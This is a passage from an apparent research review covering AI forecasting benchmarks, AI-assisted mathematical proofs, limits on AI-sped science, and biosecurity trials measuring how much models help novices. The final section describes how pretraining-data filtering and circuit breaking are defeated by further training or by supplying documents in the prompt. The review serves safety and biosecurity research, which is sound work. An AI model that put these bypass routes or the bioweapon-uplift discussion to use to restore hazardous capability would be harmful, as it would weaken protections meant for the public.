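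GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 points at the higher setting and 4.6 at the standard one, where 0 is the average of all participants. These bots simply searched for news and then reasoned about it, so most of the gain probably came from better judgement rather than more evidence. Murphy's system may have gained less because its medium budget was already enough, which would fit the levelling off in FutureSim.

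### Mistaken memories

Stored knowledge can also mislead a forecaster. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon, 2026) tested four models without search on questions from the prediction market Polymarket. For each question, it identified the ten most similar past questions and checked whether the model remembered their outcomes.

Models forecast worse when they misremembered similar events. Each wrong memory among the ten was associated with about 0.02 more squared error than a partly correct one, and each missing memory with about 0.007 more.

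The study doesn't show that wrong memories cause bad forecasts, because having little training data on a subject could cause both. Market prices were also the only benchmark for forecasts on questions that were still open. But if wrong memories cause some of the errors, longer thinking without search could make forecasts worse, since it led some models to state more false facts in the recall experiments.

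### Which evidence the models missed

Tao and colleagues investigated why their models trailed the market by giving a language model the outcomes and asking it to explain the largest gaps. It attributed nearly three times as much of the shortfall to public information missing from the evidence as to misreading that evidence. The exact ratio is uncertain, because anyone who knows the outcome can easily name a fact that would have helped.

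Both kinds of failure occurred. For one album, all four search services returned forecasts of at most 46,000 first-week sales, while traders were almost certain that it would sell more than 50,000. It sold 61,000. The traders may have had sales or streaming data that the search services didn't return. Another question was whether more than 225 ships would pass through the Panama Canal in a week. Every model read that the canal's limits allowed at most 226, but three still put the probability at 43–60%, compared with the market's 6%.

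In ForecastGym, the choice of search service changed Gemini's score by up to 0.043, more than the 0.027 gap between the best and worst of the four models. But Metaculus found no clear winner when it ran DeepSeek-R1 with 11 research set-ups. These results are compatible because three of ForecastGym's four services gave nearly equal scores and one was much worse. The Metaculus comparison was also so noisy that the uncertainty range for a leading news service overlapped with the range for no research.

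### Market prices as other people's knowledge

A market price summarises what many traders know, including things that a model can't find by searching. It also saves computation, because the traders have already weighed the evidence. Alur and colleagues tested the value of prices on 76 ForecastBench questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms:

| | Brier score without the price | Brier score with the price |
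|---|---:|---:|
| Model without search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Model with search | 0.085 | 0.075 |

The market price alone scored 0.096, so a model that was given the price but couldn't search did worse than if it had copied the price. With search, the model beat the price even without being given it, though the sample was only 76 questions. On 1,610 harder questions from heavily traded markets, the price beat the AIA Forecaster, scoring 0.111 against 0.126. Combining the two did better than either alone, so the system added information that the price did not reflect.

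*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) is a pseudonymous analysis of 423,396 forecasts on ForecastBench, a benchmark that shows most entrants a market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. The benchmark's own baseline models, which lack the main entrants' tools, had a median Brier Index of 51.5 without this price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9.

Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 were clearly less accurate than the market, and none was clearly more accurate once Dominus corrected for the number of tests. That comparison is a little harsh, because it uses the market price on the day the forecasts were due, which was more accurate than the older price in the prompt. But 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries did no better than copying the older price.

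### The dispute over superforecasters

Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. The top system came from Cassi AI, and others came from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which the institute considers the better test of judgement about one-off events.

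The institute acknowledged that finding no significant difference is more consistent with parity than with an AI lead, and that its human forecasts dated from 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* made three main objections. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but anyone can check most of its points.

One objection concerns the human baseline. According to Dominus, 39 superforecasters made one set of forecasts on 21 July 2024, while the AI systems answered later questions and kept improving, so the institute has to adjust for differences in difficulty. Good Judgment adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although research has found that teams do better, and that they barely updated their forecasts. The comparison may therefore understate what they can do.

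Changes in the published scores make the comparison between superforecasters and AI harder to follow. In April, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, superforecasters led the nearest AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August, they trailed Cassi's system by 75.6 to 76.6. Dominus found that the superforecasters' index had fallen because the benchmark's scale had changed, while their performance relative to the market had not fallen. Scores from the same day are still comparable, but a drop in the superforecasters' score over time doesn't show that they got worse.

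Good Judgment also objects to the choice of questions. One market question was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which a system can largely answer from climate data. The company says its clients more often ask about new political situations and risks with little data. Parity on ForecastBench is therefore weaker evidence of how systems would perform on questions where no one has collected the relevant data.

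The last objection is that AI systems may be copying market prices. Forecasts by an older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. The superforecasters saw prices too, so this doesn't obviously make the comparison unfair. But it does change what parity means, because both sides started from the crowd's knowledge and could improve on it only a little. Cassi's system and the superforecasters each beat the market price by similar margins when tested on their own.

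The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but had apparently published no results by early December.

### Live contests with human forecasters

Metaculus avoids the problem of an old baseline by recruiting professional forecasters for each tournament. In its spring 2026 contest, ten professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with each other, while the bots couldn't see their forecasts. Metaculus compares the combined forecast of the ten best bots with that of the ten professionals. On a yes-or-no question that resolves yes, the bots' score is

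$$100\,\ln\left(\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{professionals}}}\right)$$

A negative score means that the bots gave the right answer a lower probability than the professionals did. The bots' average score was −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025, which corresponds to a probability about 18% lower than the professionals'. It rose to −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports −0.26 for summer 2026. Neither of the 2026 differences between bots and professionals is statistically significant.

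These results address two of Good Judgment's objections, since the human forecasts were fresh and the professionals could work together. They also supersede a point in its July article, which cited the professionals' large lead in earlier Metaculus tournaments. The best bots now forecast about as well as a strong human team on questions that resolve within a few months. Still, four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot in the summer contest.

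Both the models and the systems around them changed, so the improvement does not measure inference scaling. The surrounding systems seem to matter more than they used to. The best of Metaculus's own bots, which use a simple prompt, came 2nd out of 96 in the second quarter of 2025 but 18th out of 173 in spring 2026, despite using a newer model. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. It also points out that nobody yet knows how well AI handles conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

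## Case reports of AI discoveries in science

The answer to a mathematical question already follows from the axioms, so extra computation can be enough to discover it, whereas a forecaster has to wait for events. In 2026, AI models settled several of the most famous open problems in mathematics, though they also relied on earlier mathematics, newer models and, in some cases, expert guidance. In medicine, chemistry and biology, researchers have to observe something new, so the speed of discovery depends largely on experiments.

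### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A carefully spaced square grid gives about $n^{1+C/\log\log n}$ pairs, where $C$ is a constant. The term $C/\log\log n$ shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better than the grid.

OpenAI (2026) announced in May that an internal model had disproved this. For infinitely many values of $n$, the model's construction gives at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs, for some fixed $\delta > 0$. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014.

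OpenAI ran the model on a collection of Erdős's problems, and the model solved this one without human help. The company had not trained it specifically for mathematics or built software to guide its search. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, names one person who ran the model and two who verified the proof. Outside mathematicians also checked the proof.

The proof uses tools that algebraic number theorists knew well but had not applied to this problem. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model had not invented anything fundamentally new. So the model probably had the necessary knowledge from training, and the hard part was finding the right combination of tools. *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths*, from the newsletter Understanding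 AI, points out that few people both know this number theory and care about the unit distance problem. Jacob Tsimerman, who did both, had considered a similar approach but dropped it because such attempts take a long time and often fail.

After the discovery, OpenAI tested how often its model solved the problem with different amounts of inference compute. Even with the largest token budget, it succeeded only about half the time. GPT-5.5, which was already publicly available, also found a disproof when a mathematician gave it a small hint. This suggests that GPT-5.5 had the facts it needed but required help choosing an approach. But the hint came after OpenAI's announcement, so this success doesn't show that GPT-5.5 would have found a disproof alone if run for longer.

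### From a million tokens to 130 billion

The Jacobian conjecture held that a map built from polynomials can be reversed by another such map if a certain determinant, which measures how the map stretches space near each point, is a nonzero constant. In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample in three dimensions. He had used Claude Fable 5, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz confirmed the counterexample with proof-checking software in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026). They note that Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question.

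Anyone can check the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture by calculating its Jacobian determinant and finding two inputs that give the same output. But in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that brute force was highly unlikely to have found it. The search therefore needed some knowledge of which candidates were promising.

A result from August comes with a much fuller account of how the model worked. Certain zeros of a function determine the distribution of prime numbers, and the Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all of these zeros lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them do. Anthropic reports that an unreleased research version of Claude raised this bound to 67.2%, using 31 million output tokens.

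Claude first tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. When an employee asked it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed each other's work. The successful argument combined two recent lines of research with a paper from 2000. Claude also downloaded 54 papers to check that nobody had already published the result.

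The employee was not a mathematician and mostly sent messages such as "keep going", which contained no mathematics. These messages may still have mattered a great deal, because if he had stopped after the first 650 failures, the session would have looked like evidence that the model couldn't make progress.

In September OpenAI used far more computation on the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether smooth fluid motion in three dimensions can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can. The company told reporters that roughly 10,000 agents worked on the problem at a cost of "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The agents found the proof in about 88 hours.

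| Result | Output tokens | Cost at $50 per million output tokens |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unit distance disproof | 1–2 million (estimate) | $50–100 |
| Share of zeros on the line | 31 million | about $1,600 |
| Navier–Stokes proof | about 130 billion | about $6.5 million |

The price is the one used for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026). Nobody outside the companies knows what the internal models cost to run. The first row comes from *On LLM Math Capabilities* (Rybin, 2026), which assumes that OpenAI's 120-page summary of the model's reasoning was a twentieth of the original length. That row covers one successful attempt, while the Navier–Stokes figure includes every agent's failed attempts, so the gap between the two figures overstates the difference in difficulty.

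The Navier–Stokes effort also benefited from outside information. OpenAI started it after hearing rumours that two problems of this rank had been solved, which suggested that a solution was within reach and made a large search seem more worthwhile. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, had been working on related problems for almost a year with the help of Claude and OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work. It thought it unlikely, but could not rule out, that data derived from their use of its products had helped to improve its models.

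### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had developed with Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step of a proof. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several independent programs had checked the logic.

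Expert guidance mattered much more here than in August. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account, in which he had the idea of combining two techniques that worked in a simplified setting and guided Claude to the corresponding setting for the real problem. Claude then supplied many of the decisive steps and, in Alpöge's words, "far outpaced me near the finish line".

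Some of the necessary ideas may also have been very new. Alpöge's timeline starts with a mathematical result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends on 16 November with the proof of a more general form of the hypothesis. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that AI also proved a weaker version in October and that human experts worked through the argument. Someone running the same model for longer in September would have lacked whatever these results contributed.

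Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out that Alpöge did not say how much of Anthropic's computing power he used. The proof's length gives a rough minimum. Unless ordinary software generated some of the code, writing it once at 10 tokens a line would take 170 million tokens, more than five times as many as the August result.

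### Cryptography

Cryptographers publish the exact definition of an encryption scheme, so whether an attack on it exists is a mathematical question, unlike whether an attack on a company's network will work. Willison (2026) reports in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that Anthropic spent $100,000 on tokens in July for a search in which Claude found cryptographic weaknesses.

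The prompts specified "genuinely hard findings". A longer search might find stronger attacks or run into a mathematical barrier, and nobody can tell which from one successful search.

### Answers that people had already written down

Some apparent discoveries turned out to be retrieval of published results. In October 2025 OpenAI employees announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, replied that "open" on the site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing solutions in published papers. This was still useful, since the papers could be old and use different terms for the same idea.

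In other cases, the method was already published, but applying it took a great deal of work. Nobody had translated the whole proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer could check. A community effort to do this in Lean had started in 2024 and was expected to take years. Anthropic reports that Claude finished the task in 11 days, largely on its own, writing 13 million lines of code and proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. Mathematicians had already provided the main ideas, so Claude could do most of the rest with computation. This result also suggests that much of the 17-million-line Riemann proof may consist of spelling out known mathematics.

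The search for elliptic curves of high rank also combined an old idea with heavy computation. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to a certain kind of equation, and its rank measures how plentiful its fractional solutions are. AI-assisted searches in 2026 used a technique for working out where to look that Noam Elkies had pioneered in 2006.

### Missing failures and missing comparisons

Companies have good reason to announce successes and little reason to list the problems their models failed to solve. In August OpenAI published solutions to ten problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade, and said that each had cost less than $2,000. Willison noted that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. If it had tried 1,000 problems at that price, each solution would have cost $200,000, including the failures.

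Rybin estimates that GPT-5.5 Pro solves about 0.4% of minor open problems in one attempt. He thinks this mostly reflects a small set of problems that the model can solve, rather than a small chance of solving any problem, but says more experiments are needed to tell. If he is right, repeated attempts would soon exhaust that set, and multiplying 0.4% by the number of attempts would greatly overestimate the number of solutions.

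OpenAI's September campaign is unusual because some of its failures are visible. The agents worked on every open Millennium Prize problem, famous questions that each carry a $1 million reward, and a few others. They used about 300 billion output tokens, of which around 170 billion went to problems other than Navier–Stokes. The Riemann hypothesis, one of the prize problems, stayed open for another ten weeks. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that OpenAI released 706 significant results at once in October, but a success rate can't be calculated from the number of successes alone.

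The other difficulty is that the reports lack a comparison run. A company would have to give an older model the same problems, tools, papers and token budget to separate the effect of inference compute from that of new training. It would also have to run the new model without expert guidance to measure the effect of that guidance. OpenAI's test of the unit distance problem comes closest, since it varied its models' compute budget on the same problem. But OpenAI chose that problem because a model had already solved it, which makes extra computation look more reliable than it would on problems whose outcome nobody knew in advance.

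### Diagnosis as a series of tests

Williams suggests that the ability behind these proofs may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. One reason might be missing information. A doctor who hears only that a patient has a fever can't deduce the cause, however long she thinks.

Microsoft's MAI-DxO starts with a short description of a patient and can then collect more information, by asking questions or ordering tests, or give a diagnosis. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori et al., 2025) tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. At its most accurate setting, it diagnosed 85.5% of them correctly, compared with about 20% for physicians, who could not look anything up.

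The researchers also ran the kind of comparison that the mathematics cases lack. They tested OpenAI's o3 both alone and within MAI-DxO, which has the model play several roles, such as proposing diagnoses, choosing tests and tracking costs. Within MAI-DxO, o3 diagnosed about 80% of cases correctly, roughly as many as it did alone, but its tests cost about 70% less. The parameters were the same in both conditions, so better use of inference reduced the amount of observation needed.

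In the study, another model revealed each finding on request, whereas a real biopsy takes days, can harm the patient and may be inconclusive. The results therefore show how well the system chooses tests, but not how quickly it would reach a diagnosis in a hospital. All the cases were difficult, so the results also don't show how well it handles everyday illness.

### Drugs, materials and hypotheses

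In drug development, AI can help design a drug before anyone knows whether it will benefit patients. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target for treating a scarring disease of the lungs and to design a molecule, now called rentosertib, that acts on it. The company says this took about 18 months and required chemists to make and test fewer than 80 molecules. It selected the drug in February 2021, but the results of the first trial designed to look for benefits in patients did not appear until June 2025.

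*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (2025) reports that trial. Over 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost an average of 20. With 71 patients split among four groups, chance could account for much of the difference. Researchers need larger trials to learn how patients respond to the drug, because they can't work that out with more inference compute.

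Materials can be faster to test, but researchers still need experiments to correct the designs. Microsoft's MatterGen, a model that proposes crystal structures with requested properties, designed a material to have a stiffness of 200 gigapascals. Researchers made a sample and measured 169, about 15% below the target. That error may be acceptable for some uses but not others, and researchers had to make the sample to learn its size.

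AI can also propose the right hypothesis long before anyone could confirm it. In February 2025 Google reported that its "AI co-scientist" had taken two days to propose how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Researchers at Imperial College London had reached the same explanation through years of work but had not yet published it. The system had access to some of the team's earlier findings. Its proposal might have saved them from pursuing less promising ideas, but they would still have needed experiments to confirm it.

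### How far intelligence can speed up science

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, argues in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns when something else is scarce. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, and one experiment often has to finish before the next can start. Some data do not exist, so particle physicists might gain little from better reasoning until they have a larger accelerator. Some systems are so chaotic that even a vastly better reasoner could predict them only slightly further ahead. Laws and human habits cause delays too.

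A formula from computer science, Amdahl's law, shows how much the slow steps matter. If reasoning takes up a share $s$ of a project's time and AI makes it $k$ times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-s)+s/k}$$

If reasoning takes 30% of the time in a research project, even instant reasoning makes the project only 1.4 times faster. Amodei expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. If experiments took as long as they do now, reasoning would have to take at least 90% of the time for a tenfold speed-up to be possible, which seems implausible for most laboratory work. His forecast therefore depends on AI changing which experiments people do and how they do them.

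A small number of discoveries, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, have driven much of the progress in biology, and he thinks AI could make such discoveries far more often. He also argues that clinical trials are slow partly because many drugs barely work. The statistics support this, since doubling a drug's effect cuts the number of patients needed to detect it to about a quarter. But testing whether a drug causes harm after five years still takes five years, however large its effect.

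Better reasoning can also reduce the number of experiments, as MAI-DxO did with medical tests, but only up to a point. In the earlier example of 500 compounds, even the best plan may need nine tests. If each test takes a month and depends on the previous result, the search may still take nine months.

Simulation can replace some experiments when scientists know the relevant laws or have enough data to train a model. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold can predict a protein's shape in minutes, whereas determining it in a laboratory once took months or years. Google DeepMind trained it on many thousands of protein structures that researchers had measured over several decades. No comparable dataset exists for the long-term effects of new drugs on people, and building one would take many years of observation.

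## Biology trials with novices and with filtered models

Biological weapons are the main danger expected from AI that is thought to depend on knowledge. Making one has always taken training that few people have, and a model might make up for some of that training. Researchers have tested how much models help novices, both in a laboratory and at a computer. Others have removed hazardous documents from a model's pretraining text and measured what the model could no longer do.

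### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and the other 76 to use the internet only. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block some requests.

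Participants were told the goal of each task but got no instructions. They had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and they could attempt each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each one came from.

The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the model group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models greatly reducing the success rate or more than doubling it.

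The secondary results suggest a modest benefit. In the model group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (P = 0.025). These P values come from one-sided tests, which check only for a benefit, and two-sided tests would roughly double them. The model group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked across four tasks. In an analysis added after seeing the results, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

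Hong and colleagues planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would complete the core tasks. The observed success rates were so low that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is therefore weak evidence that models gave no help, but better evidence that they did not help as much as the researchers had assumed.

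The study also allows a rough comparison with the token-budget experiments, because participants used between almost no tokens and 1.4 million over the eight weeks. Heavier use did not clearly predict success at growing cells (odds ratio 1.39, 95% confidence interval 0.71 to 2.73). But participants chose how much to use the models, and those who were stuck may have asked more questions, which could hide a real benefit.

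The trial made some things easier than they would be for an attacker. The researchers supplied a working laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into one project. But the trial may also understate the help a model can give, because participants had only four hours of training in using models, and 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture for a model to interpret.

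### Bad advice and unskilled hands

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis by RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, casts doubt on the explanation that novices had good advice but lacked the practical skill to follow it. The researchers read the model group's conversations and laboratory notebooks, concentrating on the DNA task. In the first step of that task, participants picked the right pieces of DNA from a supplied list, which needs no manual skill.

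The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having picked correctly, because their requests included the right pieces. The notebooks showed that only 33 used the right pieces in their last attempt, and four of those used the wrong method, which left 29 with a workable plan. Of those 29, 12 succeeded, or 41%. Dividing by the original 56 instead gives 21%.

The 41% may be too optimistic for everyone else, since people who planned well may also have worked more carefully. But 31 of the 60 could not have succeeded in their last attempt, however good their lab skills were. Participants had the sequences of all the pieces and of the finished products, so they had the information needed to choose. The 31 were held back by the model's poor reasoning or by prompts that left out what it needed, and better models could fix much of that. Rodriguez and colleagues report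 that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found.

No published laboratory trial of comparable size seems to have tested whether 2026 models help novices more. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices wrote plans with help from either the company's Beam model or another model, Kimi K3. The Beam group's plans scored lower, but nobody tried any of them in a laboratory. Reflection says its laboratory trials for more capable models are at an early stage.

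### Expert-level answers at a computer

Models help novices much more when the whole task is on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Access to models multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%.

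Novices using models outscored experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests for which expert scores were available. One was the Virology Capabilities Test, on which novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, while experts scored 22.2%. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development* explains that each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. The test's designers wanted questions whose answers matter in laboratory work and are hard to find by searching the web.

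METR (2026) reports that o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Models have therefore learned at least some of what experts usually pick up through practice. But participants in the laboratory trial also had o3, and it did not clearly improve their results.

The novices partly limited the results. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% working alone, while novices with models scored 25.3%. Someone who can't tell a good answer from a bad one may reject the model's correct advice or fail to ask the right question.

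On one task, Zhang and colleagues gave every novice the central research paper. Novices with models scored 53.4% and those without scored 58.2%, which is not a clear difference. One would expect this if models had helped on the other tasks mainly by supplying missing knowledge. But the evidence is weak because the models did not receive the paper, some of them refused to help, and the researchers accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions.

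Other tests have models work without a novice. Leading models match or exceed experts on *ABC-Bench* (2026), which covers tasks that combine biology with software. In a separate test, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote and ran instructions that got a laboratory robot to assemble DNA correctly. Models do worse on more realistic questions, though. *LABBench2* (2026) replaced multiple-choice questions with open answers and required models to find or read the relevant files, and accuracy was 26–46% lower than on the earlier version of the benchmark.

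Designing experiments is harder still. In *TwinLab-Bench* (2026), models plan their own experiments on simulations, based mostly on real data, of real laboratories. The strongest model averaged less than 50 out of 100. Claude Opus 5.5's most common experimental error was accepting an explanation without running a test that could rule out alternatives.

In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) had seven models operate specialised biology software. Adding more biological detail to the prompt did not reliably improve the results, and failures often came from mishandled data. On this task, the models often lacked reliable working methods more than they lacked facts.

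### The dispute over tacit knowledge

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes that models may help far more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. A long debate about tacit knowledge concerns whether that gap protects anyone.

Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* makes the case for a lasting barrier. AI changes a great deal if the hard part of making a weapon is finding information, but it adds much less for now if the hard part is carrying out procedures that depend on feel, judgement and years of practice. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* adds that a weapons programme also has to combine many stages of work and build an organisation that lasts. On this view, a novice could still be far from a weapon even with a model's help at each step.

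RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* disagrees and warns that relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. It mainly argues that people can describe in words what makes such projects succeed, so models can pass it on. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, likewise says that models can help users replace knowledge that once took decades of experience to acquire.

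Part of the disagreement comes from using "tacit knowledge" to mean different things. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) distinguishes judgement that experts could write down but usually haven't, bodily skill such as muscle memory, and knowledge spread across a team. A model can explain the expert judgement if its training text contains enough traces of it. Bodily skill takes practice, and a novice working alone with a chatbot has no team to draw on.

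Jia and colleagues also rank skills by how long they take to learn. Basic manual techniques take days with supervision and weeks without, while diagnosing a failure that no document describes takes years of experience. They argue that the simplest path to misuse needs only the basic skills. This central claim is hard to settle in public because the evidence could be hazardous.

The trial by Hong and colleagues offers some evidence for each side. More than half of the internet group managed to grow cells, which was expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. Participants had unlimited attempts, and the feedback from these seems to have made up for the lack of a mentor. But only 9 of the 153 participants completed all three core tasks, even with a laboratory provided. Both groups also rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because some skills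 are easier to copy from a video than from text.

The models' ability to interpret images made no visible difference in that trial. People who uploaded more pictures were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, although they chose how many to upload, as they did with tokens.

Automation could eventually make manual skill less important. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn ordinary requests into experiments and coordinate the instruments that run them. People still built the laboratory, prepared and restocked its supplies, and dealt with some equipment failures. The demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, without living cells, and did not test whether a novice could use the system for anything dangerous.

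Forecasters expect other barriers to remain even if models become much more helpful. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they considered a hypothetical future trial in which models made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

### Models that never read the hazardous text

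Trials with people can't separate the effect of a model's knowledge from how well its user draws on it, but experiments with pretraining text can, because researchers control the text used to train the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on unfiltered text. For another, they removed every document containing at least two terms from a list linked to hazardous biology, which excluded 8–9% of documents. For a third, they used a more selective filter in the last stage of training, where it excluded about 5%.

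O'Brien and colleagues measured what the filtered models had lost with questions about facts that are related to biological threats but harmless in themselves. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46% on the standard version of this test, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, they hid the options from the model and compared the probabilities it assigned to each answer. The filtered models scored at about the level of chance on that version. The researchers saw no decline in abilities unrelated to biology, which they tested with questions on general knowledge, common sense and reading.

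Anyone with a model's weights can try to restore the filtered knowledge through further training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of such training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. But 300 million tokens is less than 0.1% of the text in their original training, and the further training took only about 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that collecting good text would be a bigger obstacle for an attacker than the computation.

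#### Giving the documents back

Filtering did not stop the models from using hazardous information supplied in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers and gave the models the matching summary with each question. Filtered and unfiltered models both did well. Filtering the pretraining data had removed facts but not the ability to read about the subject and answer questions on it, so a search tool could undo much of the protection. But the questions were easy for a model that had the summary, so the results do not show that a filtered model could plan a complicated project from many papers.

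Circuit breaking, another safeguard, trains a finished model so that hazardous material disrupts its internal processing. Models with this safeguard often failed even when the answer was in the prompt. But no model resisted an attack that combined further training with supplied documents.

#### Whether longer reasoning could do the same

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a filtered model can recover the missing knowledge by reasoning for longer. *Deep Ignorance* could not test this, because its models were not trained to follow instructions or write long chains of thought, and they had to answer each question immediately.

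Whether reasoning could recover a fact that a developer removed would probably depend on the fact. Reasoning can't recover an arbitrary detail, but a model that knows general biology and chemistry well might infer some of the removed facts connected to that knowledge. In the recall experiments by Calderon and colleagues, thinking seldom supplied facts that models had not encoded, but those experiments tested simple Wikipedia facts, and scientific mechanisms could be quite different.

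Researchers could check whether computation replaces the removed knowledge by giving a filtered and an unfiltered model the same reasoning training, without hazardous text, and testing both at several token budgets. If the gap between their scores stayed the same as the budgets grew, computation would not be replacing that knowledge.

#### Newer ways to remove knowledge

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) points out that unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so a filter that removes whole documents must either let those passages through or discard useful text with them. It proposes filtering individual tokens instead. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Rathi and Radford with models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, in which filtering reduced performance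 on the removed subject more in larger models. The largest current models are hundreds of times bigger, and nobody has published a comparable experiment at that size.

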